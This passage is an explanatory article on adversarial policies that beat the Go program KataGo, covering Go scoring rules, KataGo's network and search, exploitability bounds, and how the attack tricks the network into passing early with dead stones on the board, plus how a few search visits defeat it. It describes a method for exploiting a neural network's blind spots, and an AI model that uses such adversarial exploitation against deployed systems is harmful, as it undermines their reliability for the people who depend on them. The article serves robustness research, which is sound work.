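# Model Flaw or Rules Problem? How to Interpret Adversarial Wins Against Game-Playing AI

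## How does a game of Go end, and how does KataGo decide on a move?

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go better than the best human professionals. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes opponents trained by the researchers that usually beat KataGo but lost to human amateurs. Observers disagree about whether the fault lies in KataGo's play or in the rules the researchers used to decide who had won.

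One of those opponents wins by getting KataGo to pass its turn too early. Judging such a win requires knowing how a game of Go ends, who counts the points, and how KataGo chooses a move.

### Stones, liberties and passes

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. A stone's liberties are the empty points directly beside it, horizontally or vertically. Connected stones of one colour form a string and share their liberties. When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy string, the whole string comes off the board. The American Go Association (AGA) *Concise Rules of Go* (1991) forbid players to leave their own stones without liberties or to recreate an earlier board position with the same player to move. The ban on repeating positions is a form of the superko rule, and it stops the two sides from capturing and recapturing one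 stone for ever.

Because self-capture is banned, a group can become permanently safe from capture. Suppose a black group encloses two separate empty points, which players call eyes. White would have to fill both to capture the group, but cannot play in either one, because the white stone would have no liberties and would capture nothing while Black still had the other eye. The opponent can usually capture a group that cannot make two eyes or connect to a group that has them.

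A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row stop the game. People pass once they see nothing left to gain, often leaving dead stones on the board (stones that could not avoid capture if play continued).

Players count points in one of two ways. Area scoring gives a player her living stones plus the empty points they surround. Territory scoring, the Japanese and Korean method, gives her the surrounded empty points plus the prisoners she has taken. According to the British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules*, the results usually agree to within one point. The methods differ in whether a player loses points by capturing dead stones. Under territory scoring, an unnecessary move inside her own territory loses a point. Under area scoring it doesn't, because the new stone is worth as much as the empty point it covers. Once no contested points remain, she can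 therefore capture the dead stones without lowering her score.

White also receives komi, a fixed bonus for moving second. The AGA sets it at 7½ points, and Wang and colleagues used 6½ in their matches. The half point rules out ties.

### Who decides which stones are dead?

When two people finish a game, they agree which stones are dead, remove them and count the score. This works because both players can read the position and are willing to admit what they see. The Nihon Kiin asks players for "good sense and mutual trust" in its *Japanese Rules of Go* (1989).

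If the players disagree about which stones are dead, they usually resume play. Under the AGA's rules, the opponent of the last player to pass moves first, and a player who claims that a stone is dead can try to capture it. If both players then pass twice in succession and still disagree, every stone left on the board counts as alive. Under the Japanese rules, either player may ask to resume, and the other then moves first. If the players discover a move that would change the result, but neither asks to resume and they still cannot agree to end the game, both lose. On KGS, an online Go server, players using the Chinese or AGA settings resume the game and play the position out.

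John Tromp and Bill Taylor wrote a set of rules whose core needs no agreement at all. Tromp and Taylor, in *The game of Go*, say that an empty point "reaches" a colour if a path of adjacent empty points leads from it to a stone of that colour. After two consecutive passes the game is over, and the score is:

**player's score = her stones on the board + the empty points that reach only her colour**

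Under this formula, a dead stone earns its owner a point like any other stone and keeps the opponent from scoring the empty points around it.

*Tromp-Taylor go rules explained*, a teaching note on a University of Alberta website, gives an example on a board two points high and three wide. Black has stones on both points of the middle column, and White has one stone on the left. Black scores 4, for its two stones and the two empty points on the right, which reach only Black. White scores 1 for its stone. The empty point on the left reaches both colours, so it counts for neither, and Black wins by 3. If the players agree that the white stone is dead and remove it, Black owns all six points and wins by 6. Black could also win by 6 without an agreement, by playing on the empty point on the left and capturing the stone.

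On a full-sized board, the difference can be several times the komi. Suppose a black wall encloses a connected region of 30 points that is empty except for one hopeless white stone. If the stone is removed before scoring, Black scores 30 points there. If it stays, the other 29 points reach both White and Black, so Black scores nothing there and White scores 1. The result changes by 31 points, even though no competent player would bother to capture that stone in a friendly game.

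Tromp and Taylor knew people would find this tiresome, so they offer an amendment as a shortcut. After two passes, the players may agree on which points to empty, and the game ends as it stands only after four passes. Taylor regards the rules without the amendment as the ones to use for computers and game theory.

A program that learns by playing itself needs a winner for each of millions of games, with no second person to consult and no referee. It could use its own estimate of which stones are dead, but that estimate is worthless early in training, and later any error in it would decide games and affect what the program learns next. In the forum thread *KataGo planned rules*, KataGo's author David Wu, posting as lightvector, asked for a ruleset that determines the status of stones without hypothetical play or rolling back the game. Even the Japanese-style option in KataGo's *Supported Go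 Rules* works this way. Two extra phases of ordinary play replace the players' discussion of which stones are dead, and in the second phase each move earns a compensating point, so capturing dead stones doesn't lower a player's score.

### From position to move

KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), the network takes as input the stones on the board, the most recent moves and some precomputed features such as liberties. Its policy output gives a probability for each possible next move, including a pass. A separate branch computes the pass probability from a summary of the whole board, because a pass has no location. The network's value output estimates how likely the player to move is to win.

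The search then builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each step starts from the current position and walks down the tree, choosing at every point the move *c* with the highest value of

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average evaluation of the positions the search has examined after move c, P(c) is the probability the policy output gives that move, N(c) is the number of times the search has taken it, and N is the sum of N(c) over all the moves available at that point. The first term favours moves that have led to good evaluations. The second favours moves that the network rates as likely but the search has rarely tried.

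Suppose the policy output gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2, and the search has tried A eight times with an average evaluation of 0.1 and B once with an evaluation of 0.3. The formula gives A about 0.39 and B 0.63, so the search explores B next, even though the policy output gave A a higher probability. When the search ends, KataGo chooses a move based on how often it explored each one, strongly favouring the most explored.

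KataGo's number of visits is the number of positions it examines before a move. With one visit, it does no search and plays straight from the network's policy output. Wang and colleagues estimated that, with one visit, the strongest network of the time was about as good as a top-100 European player, and that with 4,096 visits it was much stronger than the best humans.

The number of visits also affects how KataGo handles the end of the game. When a line of search reaches a finished game, KataGo uses the actual result under the rules in force instead of the network's estimate. So if the search tries a pass and then a pass by the opponent, it gets the real score. With one visit, KataGo doesn't check a pass against the scoring rule before playing it.

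The network learns both outputs from self-play. In Wu's main run, KataGo started from random moves and played 4.2 million games against itself over 19 days. Training pushes the policy output towards the moves the search preferred, and the value output towards the eventual winner. Wu also forced some odd openings and unlikely moves into the games so that the network would train on positions two strong players would never reach. Still, the data come overwhelmingly from KataGo playing itself, so a weakness that neither copy exploits can survive a lot of training.

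The training rules decided who won each game the AI learned from. Wu based them on Tromp-Taylor but added a step before scoring, which removes enemy stones from territory enclosed by groups that the opponent could not capture even if their owner passed for the rest of the game. He also varied the rules from game to game and gave the network the current rules as input. In the 2019 version, these inputs cover komi, the treatment of repeated positions and whether suicide is legal. According to Wang and colleagues, the inputs in later versions also specify area or territory scoring. KataGo can therefore produce different probabilities for the same board position under different rules, and a good move under one ruleset may not be good under another. Under every ruleset KataGo supports, however, the program scores the final board automatically rather than having the players agree on which stones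 are dead.

### Playing to beat one opponent

An adversarial policy is a player trained to beat one fixed AI system, called the victim, rather than to play well in general. Wang and colleagues built theirs with much the same machinery as KataGo, a network plus a search, but trained it against a frozen copy of KataGo and had it learn only from its own turns. While searching, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but could not read the network's weights, and during a game it could only place stones or pass.

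The amateurs matter because a program that beats KataGo might simply be better at Go, and Wang and colleagues would hesitate to call that an attack. They wanted a circle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateur, and the amateur beats the adversary. This suggests that the adversary has found something specific to KataGo, but it doesn't show whether that something is bad play or an odd scoring rule.

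Results like these bear on robustness, which is how well a system holds up against the opponents that are worst for it, as opposed to the ones it usually meets. Game theorists measure a closely related quantity, exploitability. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, start from the value of the game, written v*, which is the result a player can guarantee with perfect play. They then take the best response to a given player, the opponent that does as much damage to that player as any opponent can. The player's shortfall is

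v* − (the player's expected result against the best response)

and exploitability is the average of this shortfall over the two seats. Seen from the other side of the board, it is how much a best response gains above the value of the game.

If a win in Go counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the values of the game for Black and White add up to 1, because a half-point komi rules out draws. Their average is therefore 0.5, whichever colour would win under perfect play. If an adversary plays each colour equally often and wins 97 per cent of its games, the victim averages 0.03. The victim's exploitability is then at least 0.5 − 0.03 = 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

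Exploitability is "at least" 0.47 because nobody has found the best response. Finding it would mean searching the whole game tree, which Timbers and colleagues put at roughly 10^170 decision points for Go. When training finds an opponent that wins, the best response must do at least as well, so a successful attack gives a lower bound on exploitability, leaving aside sampling error in the win rate. If an attack fails, exploitability could still be high, because a better-trained adversary might have succeeded.

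The lower bound an adversary gives can be far below a player's true exploitability. Timbers and colleagues trained adversaries in games where they could calculate the exact figure. Their neural-network adversary recovered 86 per cent of it against a random player in Leduc poker, a miniature form of the game, but only 69 per cent against a player who always calls in a simplified version of two-player no-limit poker.

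Exploitability is also a crude measure of how well a program plays. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one fatal weakness and a program that resigns every game are both maximally exploitable, even though the first is clearly better. They suggest also asking how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance how much training it takes. Wang and colleagues report that their adversaries needed less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

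The lower bound on KataGo's exploitability also depends on the scoring rules, because they determine who wins a finished game and therefore affect both the game's value and the best response. A win rate under Tromp-Taylor scoring gives a lower bound for Go with Tromp-Taylor scoring. If the players remove dead stones before counting, the same final board can have a different winner, so the bound no longer holds.

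## What are the possible explanations of an adversarial win?

A Go player who loses under an unfamiliar scoring rule may have played badly, or may have played well at a different game from the one the referee scored. The same is true of a program, and telling the two apart involves four sets of rules:

- The training rules decided who won the games the AI learned from.
- The input rules are the ones the operator specifies to the network for the current game, if the network accepts such a setting.
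- The evaluation rules decide who won the test games.
- The intended rules are the ones the system's users take themselves to be playing by.

Wu varied the rules between KataGo's training games and gave them to the network as input, so KataGo learned to play under many different rules. At test time, the input determines which of these rules it plays under. For a network like this, the relevant training rules in a given game are those that were paired with the same input during training.

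A single wrong setting can make KataGo lose. Suppose the operator sets komi to 5½ in KataGo's input, but the referee applies 7½. Playing Black, KataGo aims for a 6-point lead on the board. That lead wins by half a point under the input rules but loses by a point and a half under the evaluation rules, even though every move was right for the komi the operator had set.

Even a correct rules setting can be misleading. Around the start of 2021, KataGo's developers revised its Japanese-style rules to fix the treatment of a rare kind of position. According to KataGo's documentation, networks trained under the old version may misjudge such positions even when run in the new program. The rules used in an evaluation can also differ from the intended rules despite having the same name. On the Go server OGS, the "Chinese rules" option forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position, whereas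 Chinese tournaments normally use a simpler rule against immediate recapture.

### When is a losing move a mistake?

Here, a move is a blunder under a ruleset if another move would have led to a better result under that ruleset, assuming sound play by both sides afterwards. "Result" means who wins. KataGo's search also gives some weight to the margin, as Wu explains, but an adversary's win rate doesn't depend on it. A move that cuts a winning lead from ten points to three therefore isn't a blunder. Neither is a pass in a game that was already lost, because any mistake that lost the game came earlier.

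A five-by-five board with no komi is small enough to check by hand. W is a white stone, B is a black stone, and a dot is an empty point.

**Board A**

```
    a b c d e
5   . . W B .
4   . . W B .
3   B . W B .
2   . . W B .
1   . . W B .
```

White passes, and then Black passes. If the players disagreed about the black stone on a3 and resumed under the AGA's rule, White would move first, because Black passed last. White could then capture the stone, starting with a move at b3. So the players agree that the stone is dead and remove it. White wins 15–10, with 5 stones and 10 surrounded empty points to Black's 5 stones and 5 surrounded points.

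Under Tromp-Taylor rules the stone stays on the board. The nine empty points on the left therefore reach both colours and count for neither player, so White scores only her 5 stones. Black scores 6 stones and the 5 empty points on the right, and wins 11–5.

White's pass on Board A was a mistake under ordinary human rules as well as under Tromp-Taylor. Black could have punished it by playing b3, but did not. That move leads to a seki, a standoff in which whichever side tries to capture the other loses its own stones first. White's wall would then surround no territory on the left, and Black would win under either method of counting.

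Adding a white stone at b3 removes this complication, because Black can then no longer save the stone on a3, even by moving first. If both players pass, White wins 15–10 when the dead stone is removed, but Black wins 11–6 under Tromp-Taylor rules. If White had played a4 instead of passing, she could have captured the black stone and won 15–10 under Tromp-Taylor too. Her pass is therefore a blunder under Tromp-Taylor but a fine move under the rules most people use.

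Now suppose White is a program and the test uses Tromp-Taylor scoring. If the program also trained under Tromp-Taylor, its losing pass is a model flaw. If it learned from games in which people removed dead stones before counting, the pass was correct under the rules it had learned, and the loss comes from a rule mismatch. The board, the move and the final score are the same in both cases and only the program's training differs, so you can't tell which explanation is right from the game record alone.

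### Sorting the cases

The table assumes that the input rules match the training rules.

| Under the training rules | Under the evaluation rules | Under the intended rules | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunder | Blunder | Blunder | Model flaw, without qualification |
| Blunder | Blunder | Not a blunder | Model flaw that users may not mind |
| Not a blunder | Blunder | Not a blunder | Rule mismatch |
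| Any | No determinate result | Any | Rule ambiguity |

Some combinations don't appear. A move that was not a blunder under the evaluation rules didn't cause the program's loss in the test game, though it may still be a weakness that another test would expose. A move can also be right under the training rules but wrong under both the evaluation rules and the intended ones. This is still a rule mismatch, but it is serious for users because the program was trained for a different game from the one they want to play.

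The second row still counts as a model flaw because the program never had access to the rules its users intended, so their expectations can't turn a bad move into a good one. The table includes the intended rules because they affect whether the flaw matters to a particular user. People who use a program to review their club games will remove dead stones before counting, so a premature pass may never matter to them. Someone who enters the same program in a computer tournament with Tromp-Taylor scoring could lose games because of it.

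The row for rule ambiguity covers fewer cases than it appears to. A rulebook is ambiguous about a position if people who apply it correctly can reach different results, or no result at all. This would happen on Board A as first drawn if a rulebook told players to remove dead stones before counting but didn't say how to identify them. One reader could call the stone on a3 dead because White can capture it by moving first, while another could call it alive because Black can save it by moving first. In his notes to *The game of Go*, Bill Taylor blames gaps in Japanese-style rules partly on a taste for the "beauty of omission".

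Tromp-Taylor scoring has no such gap. Anyone who traces the paths from the empty points on Board A will get 11–5. *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained* calls the rules "short and precise", and they remain precise even when they depart from custom and produce a score that looks absurd to an experienced player. The disagreement between 15–10 and 11–5 is about which ruleset to use, since each ruleset gives only one score. A critic may fairly complain that a test used the wrong rules, but that complaint needs different evidence from a claim that the rules were unclear.

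### Pass-alive groups and modified Tromp-Taylor rules

Wang and colleagues scored their games by KataGo's modified Tromp-Taylor rules, which clear some dead stones before the count. To find those stones, KataGo starts from groups that are certain to survive. A group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it with any number of moves in a row while its owner passed every time. In 1976 David Benson published an algorithm for finding such groups. Applied to White, it works like this:

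1. List all of White's strings and all the regions they mark off. A region is a connected area with no white stones in it, though it may contain black ones.
2. Call a region vital to a string if every empty point in the region is a liberty of that string.
3. Cross out every string with fewer than two vital regions.
4. Cross out every region that borders a crossed-out string.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes. The strings that remain are pass-alive.

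Two vital regions protect a string as two eyes do, because Black can't fill the last empty point of either one when self-capture is banned.

KataGo then looks for stones trapped inside the territory of such groups. In KataGo's documentation, a region is White's pass-alive territory if every white string bordering it is pass-alive and every point in it, with at most one exception, is next to a pass-alive white group. One exception is harmless because Black would need two eyes to live there, and each eye would have to be a point with no white neighbour.

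The modified rules remove each player's stones from the opponent's pass-alive territory before scoring the board by the Tromp-Taylor formula. In the matches Wang and colleagues ran, a game also ended without any passes once every point belonged to a pass-alive group or pass-alive territory.

This changes nothing on Board A. White's wall marks off one region on its left, and most of the empty points in the a-column don't touch the wall, so the region isn't vital. Black could capture the wall by playing b1 through b5 while White passed, so White isn't pass-alive. The stone on a3 therefore stays, and Black still wins 11–5, or 11–6 with the extra white stone on b3.

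Board B has the same two walls, but White has divided the left side into two small areas, and Black's hopeless stone is in the corner.

**Board B**

```
    a b c d e
5   . W W B .
4   . W W B .
3   W W W B .
2   . W W B .
1   B . W B .
```

White's ten stones form a single string. In the upper left, the empty points a4 and a5 are liberties of that string. The only empty points in the lower left, a2 and b1, are also liberties of the string. Both regions are therefore vital, so White is pass-alive as long as the rules forbid suicide. The lower-left region also counts as White's territory, because a1 is the only point in it without a white neighbour.

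Under the unmodified rules, White scores 12, from her 10 stones plus a4 and a5. Black scores 11, from 6 stones and 5 empty points. Neither player scores a2 or b1, because those points reach both colours, so White wins 12–11. Under the modified rules, Black's stone on a1 is removed before scoring. White then has 10 stones and 5 empty points, Black has 5 of each, and White wins 15–10.

| Position after two passes | Dead stones removed by agreement | Tromp-Taylor | Modified Tromp-Taylor, no suicide |
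|---|---|---|---|
| Board A | White 15–10 | Black 11–5 | Black 11–5 |
| Board A with a white stone on b3 | White 15–10 | Black 11–6 | Black 11–6 |
| Board B | White 15–10 | White 12–11 | White 15–10 |

The condition about suicide matters because, if suicide is legal on Board B, Black can capture White with six moves in a row. The original Tromp-Taylor rules allow a player to remove her own stones by filling their last liberty, although, according to *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained*, Go programmers often use a version that forbids it. Black plays a2 and then b1, which removes her own three corner stones because they have no liberties left. She plays a2 and b1 again. This time both stones have a liberty at a1, but White has none left in the corner. Black then plays a4 and finally a5, which takes White's last liberty.

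No opponent would allow this, and the stone on a1 is still dead in ordinary play. But White no longer meets the definition of pass-alive, so the stone stays on the board and the modified score becomes 12–11. According to KataGo's documentation, Benson's algorithm needs a small adjustment when the rules allow the suicide of several stones at once. Two people who say they used "modified Tromp-Taylor" could therefore both count correctly and still report margins four points apart.

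Pass-alive is also much stricter than what players mean by "alive". Niu and Müller, in *An Improved Safety Solver for Computer Go*, ran Benson's algorithm on the final positions of 31 full-sized games between amateurs. It proved only 16.9 per cent of the points safe. Their own solver, which lets the defender answer each attacking move, proved 51.3 per cent safe. A large territory with a single wall around it, like White's on Board A, usually fails Benson's test even though any competent player could defend it. So KataGo's extra step probably leaves on the board many dead stones that two people would remove without discussion.

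Wu describes the extra step as a minor optimisation, which is accurate for its original purpose of letting a program skip captures that the opponent can't prevent. On Board B, White could have got the same 15–10 score under the unmodified rules by playing a2 and then b1. The step wasn't designed to reproduce how people agree on a score.

### Software errors and mixed cases

The remaining explanation is a software error. A bug might make a program play a different move from the winning one it chose, or it might make the referee's code miscount the final board. Asking whether a move was a blunder under some ruleset won't reveal such an error, because the fault is in the code that plays the move or applies the rules.

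Whether a failure is a software error or a model flaw depends on what counts as the AI. To block the passing trick, Wang and colleagues added code that forbids KataGo to pass while it has any legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. This created a new problem in seki, where passing is often the only safe choice. In one position they describe, KataGo with 128 visits passes as Black and wins by 8½ points. With the added code, it has to play inside the seki, loses its stones there and loses the game by 25½ points. One adversary trained against the altered program repeatedly set up such positions, but it lost to the unaltered KataGo.

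In these games the network and its search found the right move, but a few lines of code discarded it. If "the AI" means the network and the search, this is a software error. If it means the whole program the adversary played, the program has a real weakness. Either usage can work if whoever reports the win rate states which system lost.

More than one explanation can hold for the same game. Suppose a program trained on games with agreed dead-stone removal passes as White on Board A as first drawn, without the stone on b3. The pass is a model flaw, because Black could reply at b3 and win under the training rules too. If Black misses this and also passes, and the referee uses Tromp-Taylor rules, the recorded loss comes from the rule mismatch. Rescoring the final board with the dead stone removed would make White the winner, but the pass would still be a mistake.

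## How did the attack that made KataGo pass work, and how much search stopped it?

*Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, first described the passing attack in November 2022. In this attack, an adversary gets KataGo to pass while dead stones are still on the board. The paper was the first version of the 2023 paper discussed above. Every version reports that the adversary wins almost all its games against KataGo without search, but the versions differ widely on how well it does when KataGo searches.

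### Training the adversary

Wang and colleagues gave the adversary a small network with 6 blocks and 96 channels. The strongest KataGo network at the time, which they call Latest, has 40 blocks and 256 channels. They started the adversary from random weights because they had ruled out access to KataGo's weights, and because they hoped this would lead it to find weaknesses in KataGo instead of becoming a better Go player.

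The adversary then played against a frozen KataGo, using 600 visits for each of its own moves. On its own turns in the search tree, it chose moves with much the same formula as KataGo. On KataGo's turns, it drew a reply at random from the move probabilities given by KataGo's network, because the usual formula would have predicted the reply that the adversary's network thought best. This models KataGo perfectly as long as KataGo plays without search.

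When the search averaged its evaluations, it skipped positions where KataGo was to move, unless the game had ended there. The adversary's network had not been trained to judge those positions.

A random network loses nearly every game against a strong one, so it has few wins to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore started the adversary against an older, weaker KataGo network and moved it to a stronger one each time its win rate passed 50 per cent. The curriculum used six networks, all playing without search, from KataGo's best 20-block network to Latest. The adversary's network also learned to predict details such as who would own each point at the end, so it could learn even from games it lost.

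The best version of the adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9 per cent) against Latest without search. According to the final paper, training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100, an Nvidia graphics processor, or 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train Latest. The figure of 0.3 per cent in the first version of the paper compares the number of training steps, and each step takes less computation with a smaller network.

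### A typical game

The adversary first walls off a corner. KataGo takes the rest of the board, and the adversary scatters stones there that KataGo could easily capture. KataGo leaves many of them alone. Eventually it passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends with those stones still on the board. The clearing step in the modified Tromp-Taylor rules doesn't remove them, because KataGo hasn't made the area around them pass-alive.

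As a made-up example of how this produces a win, suppose the adversary plays White and each side has placed 50 stones, with no captures. White has used 20 stones to enclose 60 empty points in the corner and has scattered the other 30 so widely that every empty point outside the corner reaches both colours. White scores 50 for its stones, 60 for the empty points and 6½ for komi, for a total of 116½. KataGo scores only its 50 stones and loses by 66½. If KataGo had first captured the 30 scattered stones, it would have owned all 281 points outside the corner and won by 194½.

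The researchers examined 250 games against Latest without search. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it didn't pass. After KataGo's last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent. On average, the network predicted a win by about 135 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by about 86. The same adversary loses every game if early passes are banned, so these losses come from passing.

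Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's network misjudges these positions because they look so unlike the games it played against itself. The positions aren't too hard for neural networks in general, since near the end of the same games the adversary's much smaller network typically misjudged the final margin by about 2 points, while KataGo's was off by about 223. Wang and colleagues had turned off KataGo's optional features for human-style play, so they reject some people's suspicion that it passed early to follow human scoring customs.

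Much cruder opponents can exploit the same weakness. The researchers wrote a program that plays random legal moves as close to the edge of the board as it can, and passes when that would win the game. It won 45 per cent of its games as White against Latest without search. It won every game against the older 20-block network without search, and so did a program that placed its stones anywhere at random. Both networks became much harder to beat with just four visits of search.

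The trained adversary had still learned more than these programs, which usually beat Latest because of komi and so almost never won as Black. The adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points, and could make KataGo pass early on every board size from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19. One of the researchers, nearly a beginner at Go, tried and failed to copy its strategy by hand against KataGo with the experiments' settings.

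### Why the wins don't come from better play

The same researcher, who was weaker than 20 kyu, an amateur grade not far above a complete beginner, easily beat the adversary as both Black and White. Wang and colleagues were looking for this circular result, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo easily beats amateurs, and an amateur beats the adversary.

Such a circle can't arise if each player's results depend only on one overall level of skill. Elo ratings, a common way of ranking players in Go and chess, assume that they do. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the expected score is

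1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player would need a rating about 1,200 points above the opponent's to win 1,047 games out of 1,048. Wang and colleagues estimated how KataGo without search compares with human professionals, and by that estimate an extra 1,200 points would make the adversary roughly as strong as the top-ranked player in the world. But the adversary lost to someone below 20 kyu, which a player that strong wouldn't do, so its win rate against KataGo must come from something particular to KataGo.

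The adversary was at a disadvantage in its games against a human because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, so it planned for moves the human wasn't going to play. A generally strong player would have won anyway, but the adversary might have looked stronger with a better model of its opponent.

The adversary's results against older KataGo networks, which don't involve a human, also suggest that it wasn't winning by getting better at Go. As training went on, its win rate against the weaker 20-block network fell to about 22 per cent, while its win rate against Latest stayed close to 100 per cent. If it had been getting better at Go, it should have found the weaker network easier to beat. A separate adversary trained against the 20-block network did better against that network than against Latest.

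### How a few visits can stop the pass

A search can easily catch KataGo's losing pass, because it only has to try a pass in reply to see the actual score. It may still need several visits before it changes its move. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the policy output gives passing a probability of 0.9 and a capturing move 0.1. The search tries the pass four times. The first time, it uses the network's estimate, which is a certain win. The next three times, it follows the pass with another pass and finds a lost game, which lowers the average to −0.5. It then tries the capture once and gets an evaluation of 1.

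The search formula now gives the pass about −0.06 and the capture about 1.12, so the search will keep exploring the capture. But KataGo chooses its move mainly by how many visits each move has received, and the pass still leads by four visits to one. If the search stopped here, after six visits including the starting position, KataGo would probably pass and lose. Four visits later, the capture would lead by five to four.

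An adversary can try to predict KataGo's search as well as its network. Wang and colleagues tested two ways of modelling KataGo. The no-search model, which they used in training, draws KataGo's replies straight from its policy output. The full-search model runs a new KataGo search every time it is KataGo's turn in the adversary's search tree. This takes far more computation, because it multiplies the work of the adversary's search by KataGo's number of visits. It also can't predict every move, because KataGo's search has some randomness.

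### The win rates changed between versions

The table gives the results against Latest. The adversary used 4,096 visits for the 54 per cent result and 200 for every other exact win rate.

| Version of the paper | Adversary's model of KataGo | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No search | 32 | 80% |
| First | No search | 64 | 54% |
| First | Full search | 32 | Over 99% |
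| First | Full search | 64 | 49% |
| First | Full search | 128 | Under 10% |
| Final | No search | 8 | 15% |
| Final | Full search | 8 | 88% |
| Final | Full search | 16 | 8% |
| Final | Either | 32 or more | No successful attack |

An attack that had won more than 99 per cent of its games no longer worked at 32 visits. In the changelog for the second version, Wang and colleagues explain that they repeated the evaluations with settings closer to those used in actual matches. The changelog doesn't list the settings they changed, so it isn't clear which of them had made KataGo so much easier to beat.

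Before the revision, Wang and colleagues had reported a win rate above 80 per cent when KataGo used "enough search to be near-superhuman". That figure appeared in their abstract for a workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Another NeurIPS abstract, for *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, gives a lower figure of above 50 per cent, as does the first version of the paper. The 50 per cent claim fits the result at 64 visits, where the researchers judged KataGo to be about as good as the best human players. The workshop abstract does not give the number of visits for its 80 per cent figure.

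The final paper estimates that KataGo with 8 visits would rank among the top 500 players in the world, and that it becomes superhuman somewhere beyond 128 visits. The passing attack therefore works against a strong professional-level player, but the corrected results don't support the claim that it works near superhuman strength.

Even the 88 per cent at 8 visits depends on the attacker knowing how KataGo will search and using compute to simulate that search. With the no-search model, giving the adversary more visits didn't help. The researchers put the attack's limit at around 8 visits in *Pass attack*, a web page of example games from FAR AI, where several of them worked. In the games the adversary lost at that level, KataGo played on until the board was nearly full.

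### Could KataGo's author reproduce the attack?

After the first version of the paper came out, a participant in an online discussion relayed what David Wu had found when he tried to reproduce the attack. According to this second-hand account, Wu confirmed that the network alone was vulnerable and that the adversary's positions raised the probability it gave to passing. But when he had KataGo search positions from the published games even slightly, it no longer chose to pass.

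The participant listed some possible reasons. The researchers had used an older version of KataGo and modified it for their experiments. There might also be a bug in KataGo's code for playing matches against itself, which Wu apparently found quite plausible. Wang and colleagues ran most of their evaluations with that code. If a bug there made KataGo pass in spite of its search, those losses would be software errors and would not be evidence about KataGo's judgement.

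In the final paper, the researchers write that Wu confirmed the vulnerability, but they don't say how much search he used. If he confirmed it for the network without search, this agrees with the earlier account. The new evaluations were also much closer to his result, since the attack now failed at 32 visits, where it had once almost always won. That suggests something in the original set-up made KataGo pass more than it should have. It doesn't prove there was a bug, and the changelog entry mentions only the configurations.

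The 88 per cent at 8 visits and Wu's finding that a little search was enough could both be correct. Wu reportedly checked positions from games that had already been played. In the 8-visit games, the adversary could simulate KataGo's search during play and steer towards positions where KataGo would still pass after searching.

KataGo's developers later added a setting named enablePassingHacks, which changes how the search handles passes. It was introduced in version 1.12.4, described in KataGo's *Various bugfixes for search and training*, and deals with positions that the network badly misjudges but search would normally correct. If the search tries a pass in such a position, a pass by the opponent can greatly delay the correction or prevent it. For instance, the network may evaluate a doomed group as safe. If both sides pass in the search, the game ends with the group still on the board,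 and the score seems to confirm the network's mistake.

This problem differs from the passing attack, where a search that included two passes would have shown that KataGo was losing. The new version also gave more weight in its search to whether the rules require players to capture dead stones before the game ends. KataGo's release notes present both changes as a response to a "rare behavior oddity" found in the week or two before the release. They don't mention the attack, so the changes may be unrelated to it.

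Neither change would protect KataGo at one visit, because both affect the search. The passing setting is on by default only when KataGo analyses games or when another program controls it through the Go Text Protocol. Anyone repeating the original experiments with KataGo's match command would have to turn it on.

### Is a network without search a fair target?

Critics of the attack argue that the policy output was never meant to play alone. It suggests moves for the search to examine, and it can do that well even if some of its suggestions are terrible. Turning the search off to save time also makes little sense, because 32 visits were enough to stop the attack and would take about a hundredth of a second. That estimate is based on the speed reported by Wang and colleagues, who say ten million visits take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

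The comparison to amateurs is also flawed, because the circle of wins partly reflects who can look ahead. A human can look one move ahead and notice that passing would end the game, which KataGo with one visit can't do.

Even without search, KataGo's network is a strong player, and people have used it that way. Three KataGo bots without search played on the KGS server and ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th there, above humans whom the European Go Federation ranked 10th and 16th in Europe. Online rankings are unreliable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because people concentrate less than in tournaments and some of them cheat. But a separate estimate, based on games between programs, also put the network at the level of a weak professional. Yet it lost to an opponent that a near-beginner could beat, which KataGo's users had no obvious reason to expect from its usual results.

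The attack exposed an error in KataGo's value output as well as a bad suggestion from its policy output. The value output predicted an almost certain win just before a heavy defeat, and KataGo relies on that output when it searches. In this case, search could correct the error quickly because the refutation was a single pass, after which the rules determined the exact score.

Attacking the network alone is a fair way to test what KataGo's training taught it. But the network's 99.9 per cent loss rate doesn't measure how well KataGo plays as people normally run it, because a few dozen visits of search remove the problem. The same amount of search might not correct a different misjudgement by the network. If the consequences of a mistake appear only dozens of moves later, the search may have to go much deeper to detect it.

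## Did KataGo lose by its own rules or by someone else's?

In November 2022, Go players and machine-learning researchers argued online over whether the passing attack had really beaten KataGo. In the thread *Ars Technica article about go* (2022) on the Go forum Life in 19x19, CDavis7M joked that they had just beaten KataGo too. In the joke, KataGo passed because it was far ahead, but CDavis7M won because they were playing gomoku, where the aim is to get five stones in a row.

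The joke describes a pure rule mismatch. KataGo trained on Go, so losing at gomoku is no evidence of how well it plays Go. The passing attack is similar only if KataGo's training or settings used different rules from the ones that decided the games. The game records don't show whether they did, so the argument soon turned to how the researchers had set KataGo up and what its network had learned.

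### Would KataGo have won under human rules?

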